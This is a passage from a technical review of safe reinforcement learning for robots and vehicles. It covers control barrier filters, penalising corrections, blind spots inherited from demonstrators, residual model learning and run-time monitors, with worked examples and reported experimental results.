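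Overall, they advise penalising violations and training without a filter, or using a filter with a correction penalty if training itself must be safe. The first option suits a simulator because the agent has to commit violations to learn from the penalty.

### Adding a stronger safety reward

In *CBF-RL*, Yang and colleagues aim for a policy that needs no filter after training. During training, a control barrier filter corrects the learner's actions, and the reward also includes a safety term,

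w · [ min(∇h·v + α·h, 0) + exp(−‖v − v_safe‖²/σ²) − 1 ],

where v is the velocity that the learner proposes and v_safe is the filter's choice. In their navigation task, h is the distance to the nearest obstacle or wall, ∇h·v is the rate at which v would change that distance, and α is a positive constant. The first part penalises a proposal by the amount it breaks the barrier condition. The second penalises its distance from the filter's choice, but never by more than 1 before weighting. Both parts are zero for a safe proposal.

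For example, take α = 1 and a learner 1 metre from an obstacle that proposes to approach it at 1.5 m/s. The filter reduces the speed to 1 m/s. With the weights used in the navigation task, w = 100 and σ = 0.5, the learner loses 50 points for breaking the condition and 63 for the difference between its proposed velocity and the filtered one. It can gain at most 20 points per step for progress towards the goal, so the reward strongly favours slowing down without the filter's intervention.

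Yang and colleagues tested the trained policies in 1,000 random environments and counted how often they reached the goal.

| Training | Success with the filter | Success without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Neither filter nor safety reward | not tested | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Both | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The policy trained with the filter alone did worse after the filter was removed than a policy trained with no protection, probably because the unprotected policy had learned from collisions during training.

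Almost all of the safety that remained without the filter came from the reward. Adding the filter during training raised success without it by only 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The gap grew to 4.1 points when the researchers trained and tested with random disturbances to the motion (91.7% with both the filter and the reward, 87.6% with the reward alone). This is more than the choice of 1,000 test environments would explain, but Yang and colleagues do not report how much the result varies between training runs.

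The safe controller still contributed to the policy trained with the reward alone, because the reward's safety term scored each proposed action by comparing it with the filter's choice, even though that choice was not executed. Executing the filter's corrections mainly improved training, which converged faster and had no safety violations.

Training with a penalty succeeded here, whereas Chen and Liu's attempt failed. As with the quadrotor, the reward gives feedback at every step, so the agent cannot do well by waiting somewhere safe. The navigation task is also easier because the agent chooses its velocity instead of its acceleration.

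The best unfiltered policy still failed in 73 of the 1,000 environments, compared with 10 when the filter stayed on, which is a large difference for a robot that must not crash.

### A humanoid that climbs stairs without a filter

Yang and colleagues also trained policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, in simulation and transferred them to the real robot without further training. The policy sets target positions for 12 leg joints 50 times per second. A barrier function for all the robot's joints would be very hard to construct, so they used simpler models. For obstacle avoidance, the filter models only the robot's horizontal velocity. For stairs, it models the swinging foot's position and its distance from the next riser, the vertical face of a step.

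The real robot ran without the filter. When commanded to walk into an obstacle, it changed its velocity and went around. It climbed wooden steps 14 cm high and several outdoor staircases. It also managed steps 30 cm high, where a robot using a policy trained without the safety measures caught its feet and stumbled.

These tests show that a policy can carry safe behaviour over to a complicated machine. Yang and colleagues give no success rates for the robot, so it is unclear how often the policy fails. They also did not test a robot trained with the safety reward alone, so the hardware results cannot show what the filter added.

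Yang and colleagues object to run-time filters because a humanoid has limited computing power and its sensors give noisy estimates of its state. The sensing objection is much stronger in their case, since their filter is a single formula that takes almost no time to compute. On the stairs, the robot had no camera or other sensor for the terrain and relied on the positions and movements of its own body, so a filter that needs the distance to the next riser could not have run. That distance is always available in simulation, so they could use the filter to train the policy there and then deploy the policy without it.

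However, a policy may still need sensing without the filter. The robot still had to locate obstacles with a depth camera to avoid them, and an unfiltered policy can also collide with an obstacle the camera misses.

### The case for keeping the filter

If the filter stays on, filter dependence may do no harm. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that a permanent filter need not reduce the performance a learner can eventually reach. Their theorem assumes a perfect filter, which meets two conditions in every state of the largest possible safe set:

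- Every action it executes keeps the system in that set.
- If the learner's action would keep the system in that set, the filter passes it unchanged.

Suppose a learner trains behind such a filter and finds a policy whose expected return is within ε of the best possible there. According to the theorem, that policy, run through the same filter, is also within ε of the best policy that never leaves the safe set. This follows because the filter never changes a safe policy's actions, so every safe policy is still available and has the same expected return as it would without the filter. The filter also turns any policy the learner proposes into a safe one, so the learner's expected return cannot exceed that of the best safe policy. The theorem also assumes that training starts inside the safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the system nor the filter changes over time.

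The second condition is strict, and the barrier filter in the earlier car example does not meet it. That filter makes the car brake 20 metres from the wall, although the car could coast for nearly another second and still stop in time. With such a filter, the learner can at best find the best policy that the filter allows, which may be slower than the best safe one. The theorem also does not cover how long learning takes.

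A policy can satisfy the theorem and still depend completely on the filter. It may propose full speed towards the wall in every state, provided the filter's braking is the best action. But the same argument shows that an equally good independent policy exists, which proposes the actions the filter would have executed. A correction penalty therefore need not reduce performance if the filter is perfect and the network can represent such a policy. If the filter is overcautious, the penalty also teaches the learner to avoid harmless actions.

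Oh and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated car in two tasks, driving to a goal among pillars and circling quickly inside a square wall. They had to learn approximate filters because calculating the safe set exactly is impractical for this car. One filter relied on a learned estimate of how safe each action was. The other used model predictive shielding, which required each simulated run to end in a safe stop.

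With the simulating filter, the car had no violations in five training runs per task. With the learned estimate it had some, but fewer than either of the two learners without a filter. The filtered learners' final returns were at least as high as the unfiltered learners', and in the circling task the return was clearly higher with the simulating filter. A filter cannot improve the best safe policy, so the learner must have learned better in the training time it had. The violation counts cover only the training of the task policy, not the training of the filters. Oh and colleagues did not test the policies with the filter removed.

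### What happens when the filter arrives late

If a policy adapts to the filter it trains with, adding a filter only after training may also cause problems. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Turning Safety into Competence* with a game between two four-legged robots. Each robot tries to be the first to reach the other's end of a small field. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

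The researchers first trained a filter against a simulated opponent that tried to make the robot fail. They then trained the playing policy behind this filter, with no penalty for corrections, and kept the filter on during the games. For comparison, they trained four other policies without the filter and tested each with and without it. The win rates are averages against all the other methods.

| Training | Safe games, no filter | Safe games, with filter | Wins, no filter | Wins, with filter |
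|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode ends at a violation | 84.2% | 87.6% | 56.0% | 51.3% |
| Fixed penalty for violations | 75.9% | 89.2% | 52.8% | 53.5% |
| Violation budget (CPO) | 65.3% | 84.3% | 37.6% | 40.5% |
| Violation budget, adaptive penalty | 69.1% | 91.5% | 37.2% | 44.6% |
| Behind the filter | not tested | 90.0% | not tested | 76.5% |

The late filter made every policy safer but hardly helped them win. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies kept proposing unsafe actions, and the frequent corrections disrupted their play. The policy trained with the filter had learned tactics that work with it. In a second version of the game, where one robot attacks and the other defends, a late filter reduced the first policy's win rate from 68.1% to 46.0% without making it safer.

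These results support keeping the training filter on when the robot is deployed, but they do not show that the filter makes the robot safe. The robot broke a rule in 10% of games even with its filter on, because the learned filter only approximates a perfect one. A theorem in the same work extends the result of Oh and colleagues to two-player games. If the filters are perfect, two policies that are best responses to each other in the filtered game are also best responses to each other among all safe policies. The theorem applies only to opponents who also play safely.

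A real robot played ten games in each role against a person. As attacker, it reached the line in seven games and stayed safe in eight. As defender, it held out in seven and stayed safe in nine. The best of the other policies, which played without a filter, reached the line in five games and held out in six. With so few games, this is only weak evidence of a difference.

A run-time filter needs computing power and position data. In this set-up, the filter and policy ran 50 times per second on a small computer on the robot, so computing time was not an obstacle. To locate the robot and the person, the system relied on trackers on both of them and two base stations at the corners of the field. A robot in a street would have to obtain those positions with its own sensors.

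### Choosing between the two approaches

A permanent filter suits a machine that can accurately measure the quantities in its constraints and for which a single failure would be very damaging. It is also convenient when one machine has many tasks, because engineers can reuse the filter for each new policy. To avoid losing performance, they should train the policy with the same filter it will run with, and make that filter as permissive as its model allows.

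If the filter cannot run on the finished machine, as with the humanoid on stairs, the policy has to be safe on its own. The evidence favours training it with a strong penalty on unsafe proposals, and adding a filter if violations during training would do damage. Engineers still need to measure the failure rate without the filter, because none of these experiments guarantees that it is zero.

The two approaches can also be combined by training a policy to need few corrections and leaving the filter on. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) subtracted 100 points for every correction while training policies to balance simulated systems. They report that their SAC policies for a pendulum, a cart with a pole and a planar quadrotor triggered no corrections in the tests, so turning the filter off would not have changed those runs.

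Such a policy may still need the filter when conditions change. A cart-pole policy trained with another off-policy algorithm triggered corrections in only 0.04% of steps under normal conditions, but in 13.9% when Haroon and colleagues reduced the system's mass by 30%. Every episode still ended safely. Varying the mass during training removed this weakness, but engineers can only do that for changes they expect.

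## Blind spots passed from the demonstrator to the learner

A blind spot is a region of states where the demonstrator acts wrongly, misclassifies the safety of a state or provides no data, without any sign of the problem. Engineers can find copying errors by comparing the learner with the demonstrator, but this comparison doesn't reveal blind spots because a learner that copies the demonstrator perfectly has the same ones.

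*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) uses "blind spot" for cases where a learner trained in a simulator makes unexpected errors because the real world is different. A safe controller has a similar weakness, since it depends on a model that may not match the machine or its surroundings.

### A wrong model: wet and dry roads

Suppose a car can brake at 5 m/s² on a dry road but only at 2.5 m/s² on a wet one. To stop from 10 m/s, it needs 10 metres on the dry road and 20 metres on the wet one. If the car is travelling at that speed and is between 10 and 20 metres from a wall, it can stop in time only if the road is dry. A safe controller that assumes the wrong road condition misclassifies every state in this range.

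| | Controller assumes dry, road is wet | Controller assumes wet, road is dry |
|---|---|---|
| Its judgement of 10–20 metres at 10 m/s | Safe | Unsafe |
| What its filter does | Lets the car coast to 10 metres, then brakes fully | Brakes from 20 metres at 2.5 m/s² |
| What happens | The car hits the wall at about 7 m/s | The car stops in 4 seconds instead of 3 |
| What the learner's reward shows | A crash | Nothing unusual |

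The learner can correct the dry-road controller's error because the filter never stops it from braking early. But it gets no signal to brake early until it has crashed, and it may need several crashes before its value estimate changes enough to make it brake early.

The wet-road controller's error adds only a second to each stop, but the learner cannot correct it. The filter allows at most about 8.7 m/s at a distance of 15 metres, so the learner never collects a record showing that approaching at 10 m/s is safe, however long it trains. Choosing the cautious model is sensible for engineers who are unsure about the road, but training won't show them if it was too cautious.

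The car's motion gives evidence of whether the road is wet or dry, even far from the wall. Full braking for a tenth of a second slows the car by 0.5 m/s on a dry road and 0.25 m/s on a wet one. Neither filter forbids hard braking, so this test is always available. A program that compares the measured motion with the model's prediction can use the result to work out which distances are safe, but a learner that has only rewards and no model cannot.

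### Other causes

Even a controller with a perfect model protects only against the hazards that its engineers specified. Ramakrishnan and colleagues give the example of a driving simulator that contains no ambulances or fire engines. A policy trained there keeps driving when an ambulance approaches on a real road, although it should pull over. A safe controller that only keeps its distance from other vehicles would not help, because continuing to drive violates none of its constraints. The controller's filter would allow the learner's action, and its demonstrations would never show a car pulling over.

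Missing observations cause a different kind of blind spot. If the learner's input does not distinguish an ambulance from a van, the learner cannot tell apart two situations that require different actions, even with more training in the simulator. The same problem arises when the demonstrator receives information that the learner does not, as in Chen and Liu's experiment, where the learner's input describes only the closest obstacle.

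Extra information can also mislead a learner. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A driver who is braking is usually still braking a moment later, so a network can predict the driver's actions very well from the light alone. When the network drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the network may never start braking for a pedestrian. This error, in which the network treats an effect of braking as its cause, is known as causal confusion. A safe controller's corrections could cause the same error if the learner's input includes the previous action. Corrections often come several in a row, so a previous correction predicts the next one well but doesn't help the learner decide when to start correcting.

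In some states, the controller has no safe action to demonstrate. In one of Chen and Liu's tests, four obstacles closed in on the vehicle from three directions. Together they ruled out every possible acceleration, so the vehicle crashed. Two obstacles are enough if avoiding the one on the left requires the vehicle to accelerate right at 3 m/s² or more, and avoiding the one on the right requires it to accelerate left at 3 m/s² or more.

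The controller's error probably began before it ran out of options. A few steps earlier, the vehicle might still have escaped between the obstacles. But the filter adds a constraint for an obstacle only once that obstacle's index is positive, and it does not measure how the gaps are closing. Its corrections therefore do not show the learner how to leave before being surrounded.

Some filters always return an action, which can hide the fact that no safe action exists. The filter in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) can relax its safety condition by an amount called slack, which the optimisation penalises heavily. When no safe action exists, the filter picks one that breaks the condition as little as possible. If the program stores this action as a demonstration, the record looks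 like any other, although the safety guarantee did not apply. Storing the slack with each record would let engineers find these cases.

Finally, a filter can keep the learner out of safe regions even when its model is correct. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) studies controllers that would reach the goal from any starting point without a filter. Adding a filter can create other points where the system comes to rest. Suppose a robot's goal is directly behind a round obstacle. The controller pushes the robot forward, the filter cancels the push, and the robot stops in front of the obstacle. If this resting point is stable, the robot returns to it after a small disturbance, so it never collects data from the safe area on the other side.

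Chen and colleagues reduce the problem for linear systems by tuning the controller and the filter together. In their numerical examples, this can remove the stable resting points. When an obstacle leaves a hole in the safe set, the best possible result is a single unstable resting point, from which a small disturbance frees the robot.

### How the learner inherits a blind spot

A learner can inherit a blind spot by copying the demonstrator's actions. A clone of the dry-road controller starts braking at 10 metres because the controller did so in every demonstration. A policy can also retain the filter's old corrections if a network approximates them and adds the result to the learner's action, as in Cheng and colleagues' method. If the filter overcorrected at first because its model was poor, the excess remains until the learner's own part of the action cancels it.

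A filter can also pass on a blind spot by blocking exploration, as the wet-road controller does, and the effect can outlast the constraint that caused it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021), Emam, Notomista and colleagues trained a simulated wheeled robot to reach a goal while a filter steered it away from obstacles. Because the filter kept changing the robot's actions near the obstacles, the value network learned to predict low returns there. They then tested the robot in 200 new layouts with obstacles of different shapes, sizes and positions. It reached the goal in only 17% of them, compared with 81% for a learner trained with neither obstacles nor a filter.

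Emam and colleagues improved the result by changing the target for the value network. The usual target is the reward plus the predicted value of the next action after filtering, but they used the next action as the learner proposed it. The value network then estimates the reward the robot could collect if the filter stopped interfering after the current step. The filter still corrects every action that the robot executes, so training is just as safe. With this change, the robot reached the goal in 63% of the new layouts. For a simulated drone that had to stay near a safety pilot in training, the same change raised the figure from 52% to 69%.

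This method requires engineers to know which constraints will change. It also relies on predicted values for actions the filter blocks, so the predictions may be wrong. Even so, the experiment shows that part of a filter's influence remains in the learner's value estimate after the filter is switched off.

A learner can also inherit a blind spot from situations missing from the demonstrations. For example, the demonstrations may not include an ambulance, even though no filter excludes it. Disturbing the demonstrator during recording adds states that it would normally avoid, but the same controller still labels them. A controller designed for dry roads would misjudge how late the car can brake on a wet road, and its labels for the added states would repeat that mistake.

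### Whether further reinforcement learning removes the error

One answer to these problems is that the demonstrations are only a starting point, and later reinforcement learning will correct their errors. This can work, since learners have overtaken poor demonstrators in several experiments. But it requires all of the following:

- The reward reflects the harm.
- The learner visits the states where the error matters.
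- The filter, if it is still on, lets the learner act differently there.
- The learner's input distinguishes those states from harmless ones.

The reward may even favour the harmful behaviour. In *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, Kushwaha and Biron (2026) trained HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with a speed limit as the safety constraint. An unprotected SAC learner earned an average return of 7,741 and broke the speed limit in 97.9% of steps. Subtracting a penalty for each violation reduced this only to 97.8%. If a demonstrator had not shown this learner the speed limit, further training on the same reward would not have taught it to slow down. The same penalty reduced violations by a two-legged walking robot from 77.8% of steps to 13.1%, so whether a penalty is large enough depends on the task.

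A learner that needs fewer episodes is also less likely to discover rare hazards that its demonstrator left out. Suppose a hazard appears in one episode out of 1,000. A learner that trains for 254 episodes, the average for Chen and Liu's learner with only a filter, has a 22% chance of meeting the hazard at least once. One that trains for 26 episodes, the average when theirs learned from corrections, has a 2.6% chance. Engineers who shorten training should therefore use some of the saved episodes to test the learner on rare hazards.

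The wet-road controller shows how a filter can prevent correction. A filter that passed every safe action would avoid this, but it would need a correct model. A takeover rule based on expected returns, such as Xue and colleagues', might let the car approach faster, but its value estimates would have to be right for states the teacher has never visited.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that engineers should not rely on changing the policy if the learner cannot recognise the hazard. For example, a car should pull over when an ambulance is nearby and otherwise drive on, but a policy that receives the same input in both situations must be wrong in one of them. They recommend predicting where the policy may be wrong, so that it can ask for help there.

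Later reinforcement learning is therefore good at removing errors such as needless detours, which reduce reward in states the learner often visits. It can remove a dangerous error only after the error has caused harm, unless training takes place in a simulator that reproduces the hazard. It cannot remove caution that a fixed filter enforces.

### Asking an observer with a fuller view

Ramakrishnan and colleagues look for blind spots with the help of an oracle, which is a person or another system that has a fuller view of the real situation. The oracle might have an additional sensor, for instance a camera that detects colour when the learner's laser scanner cannot. They define a simulator state s as a blind spot if

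A(s_real, π(s)) = 1 for at least one real state s_real that looks like s to the learner.

Here π(s) is the action the learner takes, and A is 1 if the oracle finds that action unacceptable and 0 otherwise.

Under this definition, one unacceptable action proves that a state is a blind spot, but acceptable actions can't rule it out, however many the oracle observes. Suppose the learner's action is wrong in 10% of the real situations that look like a given state. If the oracle checks five of them at random, it has a 59% chance (0.9^5) of finding no error.

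The oracle can give feedback by watching the learner act and correcting it, which shows directly whether the learner's action was acceptable. It can also demonstrate the task while the program notes where the learner would have acted differently. These differences are weaker evidence of an error, because both actions may be acceptable. For example, braking at 5 m/s² when the oracle brakes at 4.5 m/s² is not an error if both stop the car in time.

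The program turns this feedback into a warning system in four steps:

1. Collect a limited number of labels from the oracle.
2. Estimate how reliable the labels are, and combine conflicting labels for the same state.
3. Train a classifier to predict blind spots in states the oracle has not seen. Repeat the rare examples of blind spots in the training data so that the classifier does not ignore them.
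4. Adjust the predicted probabilities to match how often blind spots occur, so that the learner can weigh the risk of an error against the cost of asking for help.

In two simulated games, Ramakrishnan and colleagues' classifiers predicted blind spots better than simpler methods and helped the learner decide when to ask the oracle. Corrections were generally informative, but demonstrations sometimes missed important errors because the oracle never entered the states where the learner would make them. In other cases, demonstrations gave the learner enough information to avoid dangerous regions altogether.

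A safe controller can serve as the oracle if it has better information than the learner, as Chen and Liu's filter does. The classifier could then predict when knowing only the closest obstacle is not enough to choose a safe action. But this method cannot reveal the controller's own blind spots. A controller that assumes a dry road will label late braking on a wet road as acceptable. The method also assumes that blind spots are related to something the learner can observe. If an ambulance differs from a van only in its siren, and the learner has no microphone, the classifier can at best warn about every van.

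### Learning the model's error

To correct a wrong model, a program can learn the difference between the predicted and the measured motion, known as the residual. Cheng and colleagues write the next state as

s_next = f(s) + g(s)·a + d(s),

where f and g come from the engineers' model, a is the action and d is the unknown error. After each interaction, the program subtracts the model's prediction from the measured next state. It fits these differences with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives both an estimate μ(s) of the error and a standard deviation σ(s). The standard deviation is large where there are few data.

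The filter then requires its safety condition to hold even if the error is two standard deviations worse than the estimate, which covers about 95% of cases. Suppose the program estimates that full braking slows the car on the wet road by 0.25 m/s in a tenth of a second, with a standard deviation of 0.02 m/s. The filter would use a reduction of only 0.21 m/s, which gives a stopping distance of about 24 metres. As the program collects more data, the standard deviation shrinks and the stopping distance approaches 20 metres.

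Cheng and colleagues' formula does not fully fit this example, because its error term d depends only on the state. A wet road changes the effect of an action, and may affect hard braking but not gentle braking. A filter for the car would need an error term that also depends on how hard the car brakes.

In the first test, the learner had to balance a simulated pendulum without letting it tip more than 1 radian from upright. The engineers' model assumed that the pendulum's mass and length were both 1.4, when they were really 1. Even so, neither of the two learning algorithms ever let the pendulum leave the safe range during training with the filter, though both often did without it.

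However, the error in this model is on the safe side. The torque needed to hold a pendulum at a given angle is proportional to its mass times its length, so the model overestimates that torque by a factor of 1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96. Before any learning, the filter therefore pushes the pendulum back about twice as hard as needed. A model that overestimated the effect of the torque would have been a harder test.

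In the second test, the learner controlled the fourth car in a simulated line of five. Its model left out drag and was inaccurate about the neighbouring drivers. The filter kept the cars at least 2 metres apart throughout training, while almost every training run without the filter had collisions.

Emam and colleagues extended the approach to round obstacles, which Cheng and colleagues' linear barrier functions cannot describe exactly. They fitted a separate Gaussian process to the error in each state variable and reported no safety violations in their experiments on learning speed. In one of those experiments, the robot was subject to an unknown disturbance that imitated a sloping floor.

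Residual learning is the most direct remedy for the dry-road controller, because the program can detect the weak brakes well before the car reaches the wall. It helps less with excessive caution. Cheng and colleagues assume that engineers have already supplied a valid safe set. The learned error changes how the filter keeps the system inside this set, but not the set itself. If the engineers included the 20-metre stopping distance in the set, the filter will enforce it on a dry road even after the program has measured the stronger brakes. The engineers would have to recompute the safe set to benefit from the measurement.

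The method also cannot detect a hazard that nobody specified, such as an ambulance, because the ambulance does not change how the learner's car moves. Sudden changes in the road surface are also difficult. If a dry road turns to ice just before a wall, the program's estimate is wrong but has low uncertainty until the program has measured the new surface.

### Checking for a filter that has no effect

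Kushwaha and Biron learn the whole model from data instead of using the engineers' equations. Their method, based on Koopman operator theory, adds 32 calculated features to the state variables and fits a linear rule for how this enlarged state changes, using 10,000 transitions from random actions. The linear rule lets the filter find a safe action quickly even if the original motion is nonlinear.

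On another 2,000 transitions, it measures how far the rule's prediction of the barrier function h is from the true value. It sets a margin ρ that 95% of these errors do not exceed. At each step, the filter then requires

predicted next h ≥ 0.1·h + ρ.

If h starts at zero or more and the prediction is off by at most ρ, the true value also stays at zero or more. The table compares the margin with how often each learner broke its constraint after training with SAC.

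| Task | Margin ρ | Steps in violation, no filter | Steps in violation, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart balancing a pole | 0.0009 | 23.0% | 0% |
| Planar quadrotor following a path | 0.0013 | 12.5% | 0.4% |
| Two-legged walker | 0.698 | 77.8% | 37.0% |
| HalfCheetah | 1.782 | 97.9% | 82.8% |

The filter worked well for the cart and the quadrotor but not for the walking and running robots. The linear rule cannot predict the abrupt changes in speed when their feet strike the ground. If HalfCheetah is exactly at its speed limit (h = 0), the filter requires it to be 1.782 units below the limit one step later, which may be more than its motors can achieve. In that case, the program uses slack to relax the condition.

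Kushwaha and Biron give another explanation for the failures. They argue that when the robot is far above the limit, any action satisfies the condition because its right-hand side is negative. But under their formula, at h = −18.8, about the lowest value they report for HalfCheetah, the predicted next value would have to be at least −0.1, so an action would have to remove almost all the excess speed in one step. More likely, no action satisfies the condition, which would also fit the high rates of slack they report for both robots, but the filter provides no guarantee in either case.

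Engineers can't reliably detect such a filter by counting its corrections, because the count can be low whether or not the learner is safe. By the end of training on a path-following task, the cart's filter corrected only about 0.02% of steps because the learner had become safe. One variant of the walker's filter also made fairly few corrections, at 6.2% of steps, but the robot broke its speed limit in 84.5% of steps. Engineers therefore also need to record the slack and the true value of h.

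Before training starts, designers can compare ρ with the usual values of h. If ρ is about as large, the filter is unlikely to work. They can also calculate how strongly an action affects the predicted h. For the quadrotor, a barrier based on altitude alone was almost useless, because thrust takes time to change altitude. Adding vertical speed to the barrier made an action's effect on the predicted h 40 times stronger.

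A filter that passes these checks may not remain effective. The program measures ρ with random actions, but a trained learner reaches other states, where the model may be less accurate. Kushwaha and Biron therefore recommend continuing to measure the error during training. They also found that early results could be misleading. After 150,000 steps, every variant of the walker's filter seemed safe because the robot had not yet learned to walk fast, and the differences between variants appeared only later.

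These checks reveal when a filter cannot do what its engineers intended, but not whether the intention was right. The wet-road controller would pass them on a dry day because its filter intervenes regularly and keeps the car inside the set the engineers chose.

### Watching the learner at run time

A run-time monitor looks for signs that the learner is about to fail. TAIL-Safe, which Ahmed and Begum (2026) present in *TAIL-Safe*, watches a robot arm whose policy copies human demonstrations. The arm has to pick up a particular sweet in one task and put an object in a bowl in the other. The monitor works as follows:

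1. Score how well the camera sees the object, how closely the image resembles those in the demonstrations, and how well the gripper is placed for a grasp.
2. Combine the three scores with weights that depend on the stage of the task, since the gripper always hides the object during a grasp.
3. Use a trained network, Q, to predict the lowest combined score between now and the end of the run.
4. If Q is negative, change the proposed action in small steps in the direction that raises Q.

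Training Q requires examples of failure, which good demonstrations do not contain. Ahmed and Begum therefore built a visual replica of the robot's workspace from 100 photographs. They ran the policy there about 500 times per task, with disturbances such as moved or rotated objects, and about 40% of the runs failed.

Without the monitor, the policy succeeded in 20% to 25% of tests with disturbances. With it, the policy succeeded in every test, including 50 on the real robot for each task. Fifty successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. The reported figures are also slightly inconsistent, because a 25% success rate in 50 tests would mean 12.5 successes.

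Ahmed and Begum compared their monitor with a common alternative, which trains several policies on the same demonstrations and treats disagreement between them as a warning. Disagreement among five policies identified failures hardly better than chance. The policies tended to choose the same wrong action. Several policies trained to imitate one safe controller could fail in the same way, since they would all learn its blind spots from the same demonstrations.

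TAIL-Safe's predictions become unreliable when objects are more than 5 cm or 30 degrees from their positions in the demonstrations. The replica does not fully reproduce contact and friction, and it predicted success for 8% of the grasps that failed in reality. The monitor also cannot warn of a danger that affects none of its three scores. For example, all three can remain high while a correctly placed gripper squeezes a fragile object hard enough to break it.
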